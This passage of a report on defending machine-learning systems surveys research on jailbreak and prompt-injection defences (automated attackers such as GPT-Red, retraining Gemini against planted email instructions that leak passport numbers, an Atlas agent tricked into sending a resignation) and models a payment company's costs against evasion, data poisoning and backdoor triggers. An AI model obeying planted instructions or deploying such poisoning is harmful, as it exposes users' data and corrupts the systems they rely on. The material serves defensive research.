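*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach. The researchers took one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods, had a language model write 1,000 variations for each method, and used these to retrain a classifier that screens prompts. The success rate of further attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same methods, and more than 15 for modified versions that the classifier had not seen. Refusals of ordinary prompts hardly rose. Writing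 more variations helped much more than using a better model to write them. However, the researchers chose the modified versions in advance, so nobody designed an attack against the retrained classifier. They also assumed that the operator would detect successful jailbreaks afterwards.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report on a similar loop in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. It retrains a small language model that screens conversations for harmful requests. A typical round takes about 16 hours:

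- 2 hours for staff to confirm a new threat and prepare at least 30 examples
- 5 hours to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples
- 3 hours to check them and choose the most useful
- 6 hours to train the new version

Some rounds need another 8 hours of corrective training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. These times start when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude the time before anyone notices it.

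From April to June 2026 the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. On the six that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, the original model had F1 scores of 22 to 84 out of 100, and the latest version had scores of 96 to 99. The loop failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples were weak in that language, and staff took over. The loop also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover requests that an attacker spreads over a long conversation.

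### Automated attackers at Google and OpenAI

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind retrained Gemini itself rather than a separate filter. The researchers generated conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and had automated attackers plant instructions telling the model to reveal private data. They paired the successful attacks with answers that ignored the planted instructions, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. Then they ran new attacks designed against the trained model. The table shows how often these attacks obtained a user's passport number.

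| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Some of the protection carried over to the calendar tool, but almost none did against TAP. The two models also differ in other ways, so retraining may not account for the whole change.

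When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts on the new model with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. This problem is common. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study of 12 defences, the majority of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12.

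Later in 2025, OpenAI applied a loop of this kind to a product already in use, the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tries an injection on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. In one of its attacks, a planted email made the agent send the chief executive the user's resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that had worked, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI didn't publish how long this took or how much it helped.

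GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained only to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It trains together with several defending models. GPT-Red is allowed to alter one item that the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It tries out attacks on the defender and submits the best one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses.

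The loop resembles RAD, but it uses a trained model instead of calculating the attacker's best reply exactly, so RAD's bound doesn't apply. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 failed the hardest test of direct injections one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

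The results were weaker on unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues kept the strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of training, and on these GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though scoring errors explain some of the failures. GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded human attack from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but a few (under 4%) of the new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same kind of scenario worked.

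### Retraining as an entry point for attack

Retraining quickly on recent data also lets attackers influence the next version quickly. Suppose a ring files 100 false confirmations in the four weeks before a retraining, when the invented company receives about 770 others. The false ones make up 11% of the confirmations if the company trains only on those four weeks, but about 0.3% if it trains on three years of data. A ring that knows the schedule can also file its reports just before the cutoff, when investigators have the least time to check them.

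Even true reports can do damage. Fraudsters could make stolen-card payments that resemble those of a particular shop's customers. The company would correctly label these payments as fraud, and the next version of the model, trained on those labels, might hold honest payments to that shop. Software that generates training examples can make this worse, because it will turn a planted attack into 1,000 variations just as it would a real one.

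Ming and colleagues require at least 30 examples and a person's confirmation before a round begins. They keep the human step to make the loop hard to poison, but they don't report testing it against deliberate poisoning.

Retraining can also remove protection the company already had. Suppose one version of the filter stops split payments so well that thieves give them up. Split payments then disappear from the recent data, so a later version trained only on that data no longer recognises them, and the thieves can use them again. Sangfor avoids this by training every version on examples from all earlier threats as well as the new one.

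### Releasing a new version

The payment company can reduce these risks by changing how it releases a new version. It should first quarantine new reports, storing them but not training on them until they pass the checks for tampered data. Reports of theft can leave quarantine as soon as investigators confirm them. Confirmations from new accounts, or a sudden cluster of confirmations for one shop, should wait.

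The new version then has to pass tests on old and new attacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack that testers discover into an automated test that each later release must pass. Sangfor releases a version if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the loop generates new data. In the remaining cases, it tries corrective training.

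Sangfor measures the drop from the previous version, so a protection could lose 5 points in each of several rounds and pass every time. Sangfor's published scores show no such decline, but the payment company would do better to compare each new version's score with the best earlier score.

People also need to attack the new version before its release. Cunningham and colleagues learned from updating Anthropic's classifiers that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit the classifier to those tests.

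Next, the company can try the new version on a small share of accounts. A trial on 5% of accounts would cover about 1,000 payments a week. If the old filter held 1% of payments, the company would expect about 10 holds a week, and 25 would be a clear warning of false alarms. But with about 112 attempted thefts a year across all accounts, the trial would include roughly one every nine weeks, too few to measure well how much fraud the filter catches. The company should assign whole accounts to the trial at random, because if it assigned each payment separately, a thief whose payment was held could try again and get the other version.

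Finally, the company needs to keep earlier versions to fall back on, and the previous one may not be enough. If the company retrains every four weeks and investigators take six weeks to discover a batch of false reports, it may have trained two versions on those reports and would need the one before them. That version would be out of date, and some thieves would already know its weaknesses, so the company should use it only until it has removed the false reports and trained a replacement. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model, so a new version inherits nothing from a discarded one.

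### The schedule with faster attackers and poisoned data

The company can adjust the cost formula from the four-week example. If fraudsters adapt twice as fast, the weekly loss grows by $10,000 a week rather than $5,000. If each retraining instead carries a 5% chance of $400,000 in damage from poisoned data, the expected damage of $20,000 raises the effective cost of a retraining from $40,000 to $60,000. The table shows the average weekly cost in each case.

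| Weeks between retrainings | Original example | Attackers adapt twice as fast | 5% risk of poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $22,500 | $25,000 | $32,500 | $35,000 |
| 3 | $18,333 | $23,333 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $17,500 | $25,000 | $22,500 | $30,000 |
| 5 | $18,000 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $32,000 |
| 6 | $19,167 | $31,667 | $22,500 | $35,000 |

The best retraining interval shortens to three weeks if attackers adapt faster and lengthens to five if there is a risk of poisoning. When both apply, intervals of three and four weeks cost the same. A company that notices its filter becoming outdated faster should therefore check whether false reports are partly responsible before retraining more often.

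The five-week result depends on every retraining carrying the same risk, however much new data it uses. If the risk instead grows with the number of new reports, at 1.25% for each week of data, the expected damage is $5,000 a week at any interval, and four weeks is still best.

Quarantining all new data for one week would cost the company $5,000 a week, the same as a week's delay in deployment. Even if this removed the 5% risk entirely, it would save only $4,500 a week, the difference between $22,000 and $17,500. That is a good reason to hold back only the suspicious reports. Alternatively, a check that halved the risk would be worth up to $10,000 per retraining.

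The company can also make its retraining dates harder to predict by choosing intervals of three, four or five weeks at random, with equal probability. A ring would then no longer know when to file its false reports, and the average cost in the original example would be about $17,900 a week, only $400 more than with a fixed four-week interval.

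## Dividing effort between the stages

Every precaution costs money or delays payments, and the invented company can't afford all of them at full strength. It has to decide how much to spend on intelligence, clean training data, robust training, safeguards around the running filter, and retraining.

### How the stages compare

| Stage | Time to take effect | Added cost per payment | Attacks nobody foresaw | Harm to honest customers | Reversal |
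|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | None until it changes another stage | None | May reveal them | None directly | Nothing to reverse |
| Checks on training data | Next version | None | Limits on each contributor help; searches for known triggers don't | The filter learns less about unusual customers | Restore the records and retrain |
| Robust training | Next version | Usually none | Some protection against similar attacks | More honest payments held | Return to an earlier version |
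| Safeguards in operation | Hours or days | Computing or staff time | Caps on losses help; rules for known patterns don't | Delays and refusals | Switch them off |
| Retraining | A week or more | None | Helps once examples arrive | New errors if the reports were false | Return to an earlier version |

Defences built into training take a long time to deploy but usually don't slow payments. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, point out that these defences require extra work only once, whereas a defence that transforms inputs or outputs delays every prediction. When a developer combines several defences, the extra work and delays add up.

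Easy reversal matters most when the company is unsure about a measure. Staff can switch off a new rule within minutes if it holds too many honest payments, but if the company wrongly discards a batch of reports, the filter trained without them stays in service until another version replaces it. The company should therefore try doubtful measures in operation first, where it has the choice.

No stage covers every unforeseen attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proves that, in a simple statistical setting, a model must give up some robustness to certain kinds of input change to gain robustness to others. It also states that training against one kind can make a model more vulnerable to another. A cap on daily refunds limits the loss from any attack, so some of the budget should go to caps even if the forecast is good.

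### Moving computation from operation to training

The company can simulate attacks in operation, where it pays for every payment it checks, or in training, where it pays for every version. Training needs less computation if

(versions per year) × (extra hours per version) < (checks per year) × (hours per check).

Suppose robust training adds 20 hours to each of 13 versions a year, or 260 hours in all, and checking a payment during operation takes ten seconds. If the company checks 55,000 of its million payments, the checks take about 153 hours, less than the added training. Above roughly 94,000 checks, the added training takes less time. The company should also move the work into training if ten seconds is too long for a customer to wait.

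The training method of Gallego and colleagues requires gradients, so it can't be used on models without them, such as random forests. For these models, they use inference in operation instead. This may need less computation than it seems. In their malware test, inference with only five sampled originals per program outperformed an unprotected classifier, and further samples soon stopped helping.

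### A temporary filter before retraining

Training and checking a new version takes time, so the company may want a simple rule that holds suspicious payments in the meantime. The rule is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes.

Suppose a new disguise costs the company $1,000 a day and a retrained filter is two weeks away. A rule that holds every payment resembling the disguise would stop 70% of the loss, saving $700 a day. It would also hold 40 honest payments a day, at a cost of $10 each, so the net saving would be $300 a day, or $4,200 over the two weeks. If the rule held more than 70 honest payments a day, the company would lose less money by waiting for the retrained filter.

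The company should also decide in advance when to remove the rule. If the new version stops 90% of the loss by itself, only $100 a day remains. The rule would then save $70 a day and still cost $400.

### When defences interfere with each other

Security guidance often recommends layers of defence, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. One reason Shi and colleagues give for training Gemini against prompt injections as well as filtering its inputs is that new attacks can get past a filter. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences that screen prompts, rewrite them or screen answers. No single defence was best against everything, but well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss in the quality of their ordinary answers. Luo and Han had first ruled out combinations that damaged ordinary answers too much,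 so their result doesn't apply to carelessly chosen layers.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that more layers of defence can make an AI agent much less useful without protecting it better against attackers who adapt. It tested an agent with 66 arrangements of 13 defences against indirect prompt injection. Without any defence, the agent completed 80% of its ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. A pair of defences that marked where outside text began and ended and restricted the agent's tools cut attack success to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of its tasks. With a different stack of four defences, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, so it did little that an attacker could hijack. When attackers designed their injections for each stack, 8% succeeded against both.

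Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 task failures with the four defences to the combination rather than to any single defence. Cleaning a document could remove evidence that a later check needed before letting the agent act. Repairing such handoffs raised completion from 5% to 35%, still less than half the undefended rate. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a simpler fault among four defences for an agent's stored memory. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one component could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because it crashed, but they warn that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

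Layers that work as intended can still disrupt legitimate use too much to justify the protection they add. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a study in which a full stack of defences raised false alarms to 21.6% and cut task success from 93.5% to 78.4%. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that, on one model, a simple reminder to the model reduced attack success by 11.7 points for each percentage point of harmless requests wrongly refused, while the layered defence reduced it by only 2.9 points. The defences also seemed about three times as protective on a fixed set of prompts as they were against an attacker with ten adaptive attempts.

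Defences from different stages can also conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested 30 pairs of defences on pictures of clothes and faces. One pair was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parts of a trained network that may contain a backdoor. Pruning cut accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% on the clothes and from 37.4% to zero on the faces, and changing the settings didn't help. Accuracy on clean pictures rose to about the level of an undefended model, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have thought pruning had improved the model.

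Evidence on how adversarial training affects backdoors is mixed. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a small trigger pattern to 5% of the training images and left the labels correct. Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. They attribute this to robust models relying on conspicuous, stable features, which include the trigger. Two methods for finding poisoned images before training also did poorly with the robust models, but a method for removing backdoors after training worked well.

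*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) found the opposite. A backdoor that always worked after ordinary training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. The labels may explain the difference. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the robust model's training error rose from 2% to 7%, as if it had failed to learn wrongly labelled examples. NeurIPS referees (2020) likewise read Weng and colleagues' result as applying to triggers that agree with the labels. Protection also depends on the attack simulated during training. According to *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), training on spatially distorted images gives notable protection against small patch triggers.

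A fraud ring could plant either kind of trigger. It could confirm fraudulent payments ending in 37 cents, giving them false labels, or make many harmless payments with that ending and confirm them truthfully. Before adopting robust training, the company should plant both kinds in a test copy of its data and check whether robust training strengthens either backdoor.

Robust training may also affect other risks. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such side effects, notes that adversarial training can make a model less private and less fair. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest that overfitting and memorisation of the training data underlie many of these effects.

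### Displacement

Protections can also affect each other through displacement, where attackers move from a protected route to a less protected one. Rios Insua and colleagues account for this by making a separate forecast, p(a | d), for each defence d.

Suppose the company also runs a European service with a separate filter, where one fraudster a month chooses between evasion, poisoning and no attack. As in the original forecast, success is worth 1 to the fraudster, evasion costs 0.2 and poisoning costs 0.5. The fraudster believes evasion would succeed with probability X and poisoning with probability Y, where X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Protecting against either attack makes the fraudster's believed probability for that attack uniform between 0 and 0.5, and lowers the company's own estimate of its success rate from 0.5 to 0.25. A successful evasion costs the company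 €100,000 and a successful poisoning €400,000. Protection in operation, which guards against evasion, costs €15,000 a month. Protection in training, which guards against poisoning, costs €20,000.

With no protection, the forecast is the familiar 67.5% evasion and 22.5% poisoning. With protection in operation only, X lies between 0 and 0.5:

- For 40% of fraudsters, X is below 0.2 and evasion looks unprofitable. Half of them have Y above 0.5 and choose poisoning, which makes 20% of all fraudsters. The other half stay away.
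- For the remaining 60%, poisoning is better only if Y exceeds X + 0.3. That threshold runs from 0.5 to 0.8 and averages 0.65, so 35% of this group choose poisoning, or 21% of all fraudsters.

Poisoning therefore rises to 41%, and evasion falls to 39%. With protection in training, Y never exceeds 0.5, so poisoning has no expected profit and nobody tries it. Fraudsters then evade whenever X is above 0.2, which happens 80% of the time without protection in operation and 60% of the time with it.

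The company's expected cost is the probability of each attack times its success rate and its damage, plus the price of protection. For protection in operation only, it is

0.39 × 0.25 × 100 + 0.41 × 0.5 × 400 + 15 = 106.75.

| Protection | Evasion | Poisoning | Total cost | Total if fraudsters never switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 22.5% | 78.75 | 78.75 |
| Operation only | 39% | 41% | 106.75 | 76.9 |
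| Training only | 80% | 0% | 60 | 76.25 |
| Both | 60% | 0% | 50 | 74.4 |

Protection in operation by itself would cost the company an extra €28,000 a month. It would lead 28.5% of all fraudsters to give up evasion, but only 10% would stop attacking. The other 18.5% would turn to poisoning, which does four times the damage. The last column shows a slight net benefit only because it keeps the original attack probabilities.

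Testing each protection separately would also mislead the company. Protection in operation adds 28 to the original cost and protection in training subtracts 18.75, so the predicted total for both is 88. The actual total is 50, because protection in operation becomes useful once poisoning is no longer worthwhile. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) recommends testing every combination of layers because no other design can estimate such interactions. This requires four tests for two protections and 16 for four.

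The order of installation also matters. If protection in training takes two months to build, the company might want to start with the faster protection in operation. That would be a mistake if fraudsters switched at once, since it would add €56,000 in losses over the two months. Fraudsters who need months to prepare accounts won't switch at once, but the possible gain is still small. The early protection saves about €1,900 a month before they switch and loses €28,000 a month afterward, so the company would break even only if they kept their old habits for about 94% of the time.

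Fraudsters switch attacks based on what they believe about the company's protections, so the company also has to decide what to tell them. If it protected the system only in operation and could keep that secret, its cost would be 76.9 instead of 106.75. If it had both protections, it would do better to disclose both, for a total cost of 50. Fraudsters who knew only about the protection in training would evade 80% of the time, which would raise the total cost to 55. Secrecy wouldn't last long anyway, because fraudsters would notice that more of their payments failed.

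In this example, each fraudster chooses a single attack, but real attackers can combine them. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) found that evasion and poisoning can make each other much more effective. The size of the displacement is also invented. The company could estimate it for real fraudsters by tightening its checks on payments and using random samples to see whether false confirmations increase.

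### How the answer changes with the assumptions

If the loss from a successful poisoning is 100 instead of 400, the totals become 45 with no protection, 45.25 with protection in operation only, 60 with protection in training only, and 50 with both. Using no protection then gives the lowest total, by 0.25.

The company can find where its decision changes by treating the damage from poisoning as an unknown, L. The total is 33.75 + 0.1125L with no protection and 24.75 + 0.205L with protection in operation only. It is 60 with protection in training only and 50 with both, whatever the value of L, because nobody poisons in either case. Protection in operation only has the lowest total if L is below about 97, no protection does between 97 and 144, and both protections do above 144. The company therefore needs only enough evidence to tell which of these ranges L falls in.

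The forecast of no poisoning holds only because a fraudster's highest possible belief, 0.5, does not exceed the cost of poisoning, which is also 0.5. If AI agents cut that cost to 0.3, some fraudsters would poison despite the protection. Protection in training alone would then cost 70, and adding protection in operation would raise that to 72 because it would again push some fraudsters towards poisoning.

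### What further intelligence is worth

Information is worth buying only if some plausible answer would change the decision. Let C(d, L) be the cost of option d. The most the company should pay to learn L is

min_d E[C(d, L)] − E[min_d C(d, L)],

the lowest average cost it can get without knowing L, minus the average cost if it learns L before choosing.

Suppose the company thinks L is equally likely to be 100 or 400. Without more information, it should buy both protections, which cost 50 in either case. If it knew L, it would pay 45 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 47.5. Knowing L is therefore worth up to €2,500 a month for as long as the decision stands. To estimate L, analysts could train a test copy of the filter on false reports and add up the fraud it misses.

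By similar arithmetic, learning whether poisoning costs a fraudster 0.5 or 0.3 is worth €1,000 a month. By contrast, using both protections is cheapest whenever a successful evasion costs more than €60,000, so a company that is sure the figure lies between €80,000 and €120,000 should pay nothing to make it more precise. These values assume the answer is certain to be correct, so a study that might be wrong is worth less.

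A questionnaire such as FRAME can help the company decide which attacks to investigate. But Shapira and colleagues designed it to score a system from its owner's description, so the company would have to fill it out again for each combination of protections.

Intelligence can also improve another stage. In Gallego and colleagues' malware test, an attacker could change one of 76 features of a program, and the unprotected classifier was right 52% of the time. Inference that treated every possible original program as equally likely also scored 52%. Using a model of what the attacker wanted and believed raised accuracy to 66%, close to the 68% on unaltered programs. The test favoured the defender in the same way as the spam test, so 66% is probably the best case.

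### When to plan for the worst case

Minimising the average cost makes less sense for irreversible damage, such as a leak of customers' records or a loss that bankrupts the company.

Under the worst-case rule, the company would assume that every fraudster chooses poisoning. The monthly costs would be 200 with no protection, 215 with protection in operation, 120 with protection in training and 135 with both. The company would therefore buy protection in training alone. If the forecast is right, this choice costs €10,000 a month more than buying both. The extra cost is not worthwhile if the company can recover from a successful poisoning by removing the false reports and retraining.

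Now suppose that one successful poisoning would close the company. The forecast still gives no chance of this with both protections. But if the cost of poisoning has fallen to 0.3, the chance of at least one success within a year is 31% with protection only in training and 52% with both. The average costs, 70 and 72, are too close to reflect this difference in risk.

In that situation, the company should first set a limit on the chance of irreversible damage and reject any option that could exceed it under plausible assumptions. It can then choose the cheapest option that remains. A limit of 1% a year would rule out all four, so the company would need a stricter measure, such as training only on reports that investigators have checked. Wrongly held payments don't need the same caution, because a phone call can usually fix them.
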